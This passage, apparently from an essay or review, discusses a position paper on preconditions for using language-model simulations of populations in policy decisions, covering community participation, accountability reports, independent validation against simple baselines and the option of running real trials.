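Legislators, agency heads and community members often lack the knowledge to question a simulation. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) argues that they then have to defer to those who can, usually the modelling team and whoever commissioned the simulation, so the simulation replaces their judgement instead of informing it. A decision about what a society owes to immigrants, for example, may come to look like a technical question about which policy scores best.

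Luo and colleagues also worry that accurate simulations could be misused. A good simulation of how immigrants respond to policy could help a government design better services or find the most effective way to deport people. Validation does not remove this danger, and may increase it by making the simulation more useful for both purposes.

They propose three preconditions for using such simulations in consequential decisions.

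1. Do not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results. Such a simulation should not play a significant role unless the developers have checked it against what members of the group report, calibrated it with their participation and disclosed what it cannot capture.
2. Do not simulate populations without their participation. The people affected should help choose the scenarios and the outcomes to measure before anyone builds the model, and should be able to contest the interpretation of the results.
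3. Do not simulate without accountability. The official record should name who made each important choice, someone other than the commissioning party should control validation, and the people affected should have a formal way to object.

Ratto's results support caution about simulating disadvantaged groups, but Luo and colleagues think there is a deeper problem than accuracy. They argue that records of a group's behavior partly reflect past discrimination, so a simulation can match those records and still present an injustice as a neutral finding. If a group rarely uses a clinic because the staff used to turn its members away, a simulation that fits the records will show little demand there.

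Where developers cannot meet the conditions, Luo and colleagues would limit the simulation to other groups and state that limit prominently. However, an evacuation plan based on a simulation without wheelchair users could still fail them, even if their exclusion is documented. Planners would have to study wheelchair users by some other means, such as a drill.

Participation could also catch errors that technical reviewers miss. But Luo and colleagues go too far in treating any difference between a simulation and a community's reports as a failure of the model. People can misjudge what their neighbours do, or what they themselves would do under a policy they have never experienced, so a difference is a reason to investigate both the simulation and the reports.

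The requirement for accountability is the easiest to defend, because it does not depend on how good the simulation is. To support accountability, Luo and colleagues call for "simulation development and deployment reports", which developers would keep updating. The reports would record who built the simulation and whom they consulted, how they validated it and why that was enough, who should interpret the results, and how earlier uses turned out. The history of use is the most valuable addition to the kind of report NASA requires, since it could show that a simulation has failed elsewhere. But developers have a reason to leave out failures, so the organisations that used the simulation should contribute to the history.

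Luo and colleagues also warn that an early, visible failure could cause lasting distrust. They cite the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which public support for nuclear power took more than forty years to recover. A policy simulation is unlikely to frighten people as much as a reactor, as they partly acknowledge. SPEEDI is a closer precedent, because Japan's regulator stopped using it after one disputed emergency. Less visible failures may be more common. If a simulation leads a city to choose the worse of two housing policies, nobody will see how the other would have worked, and the city may go on trusting the simulation.

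The case for using these simulations is strongest where the alternative is guesswork. Nobody can stage a panic at a graduation ceremony to see which exits jam. If a simulation suggests that people will head for a gate that is usually locked, a planner can go and check the gate, so the suggestion is useful even if the simulated crowd is unrealistic in other ways. Requiring full co-design and independent validation would be excessive for that purpose, but reasonable before a simulation is used to decide who gets housing. Luo and colleagues' position paper includes no experiment on legislators, so it remains unclear how often people with other sources of advice would defer to a simulation.

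### The choices left to a decision maker

A decision maker who cannot get an explanation of a simulation can still limit what it is used for. The safest results are those that someone can confirm without the simulation, like the locked gate. A predicted percentage cannot be checked this way, so it should not settle a decision on its own. Officials can also use agents to help draft questions for a real survey or find wording that people might misread.

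For anything more, the decision maker can demand a track record of forecasts on the same kind of question, recorded before the outcomes were known. Otherwise, the language model may have read the answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o put the effect of the Swedish payment at 4.2 points, which matched the published estimate, but the model was trained after that estimate was published. A modeller who switches to a new version also needs to repeat the tests, because the old record may no longer apply. Verasight cites research in which the same instructions to a language model gave different results over three months.

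Independent validation can give a simulation a track record if it has none. A health department could find a finished trial whose results are still unpublished and ask the modeller to forecast them. Someone with no stake in the simulation would then score the accuracy of the forecast effects, not how realistic the simulated answers look, against three simple alternatives: a forecast of no effect, a regression and a direct forecast from a language model. There is little reason to pay for a simulation that cannot beat these. Beating them is evidence that the simulation can forecast the effects of similar policies on similar populations, but much weaker evidence that it can do so for a new kind of policy.

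Someone also has to answer for the decision. Before the first run, the organisation can name the official who will sign the decision and require them to record what the simulation contributed and what they would have done without it. An official who can write only "the simulation recommended it" has let the simulation replace their judgement and should not sign.

The remaining choice is to decide without a simulation. For the vaccination payment, a trial with about 1,240 people in each of two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 4.7 percentage points, if 75% would get vaccinated without the payment. The payments would cost about 200,000 kronor. A trial would be slower and more expensive than a simulation, but it would measure how the people the policy is for actually respond. Where no trial is possible, an official can start with the option that is easiest to reverse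 and measure what happens.
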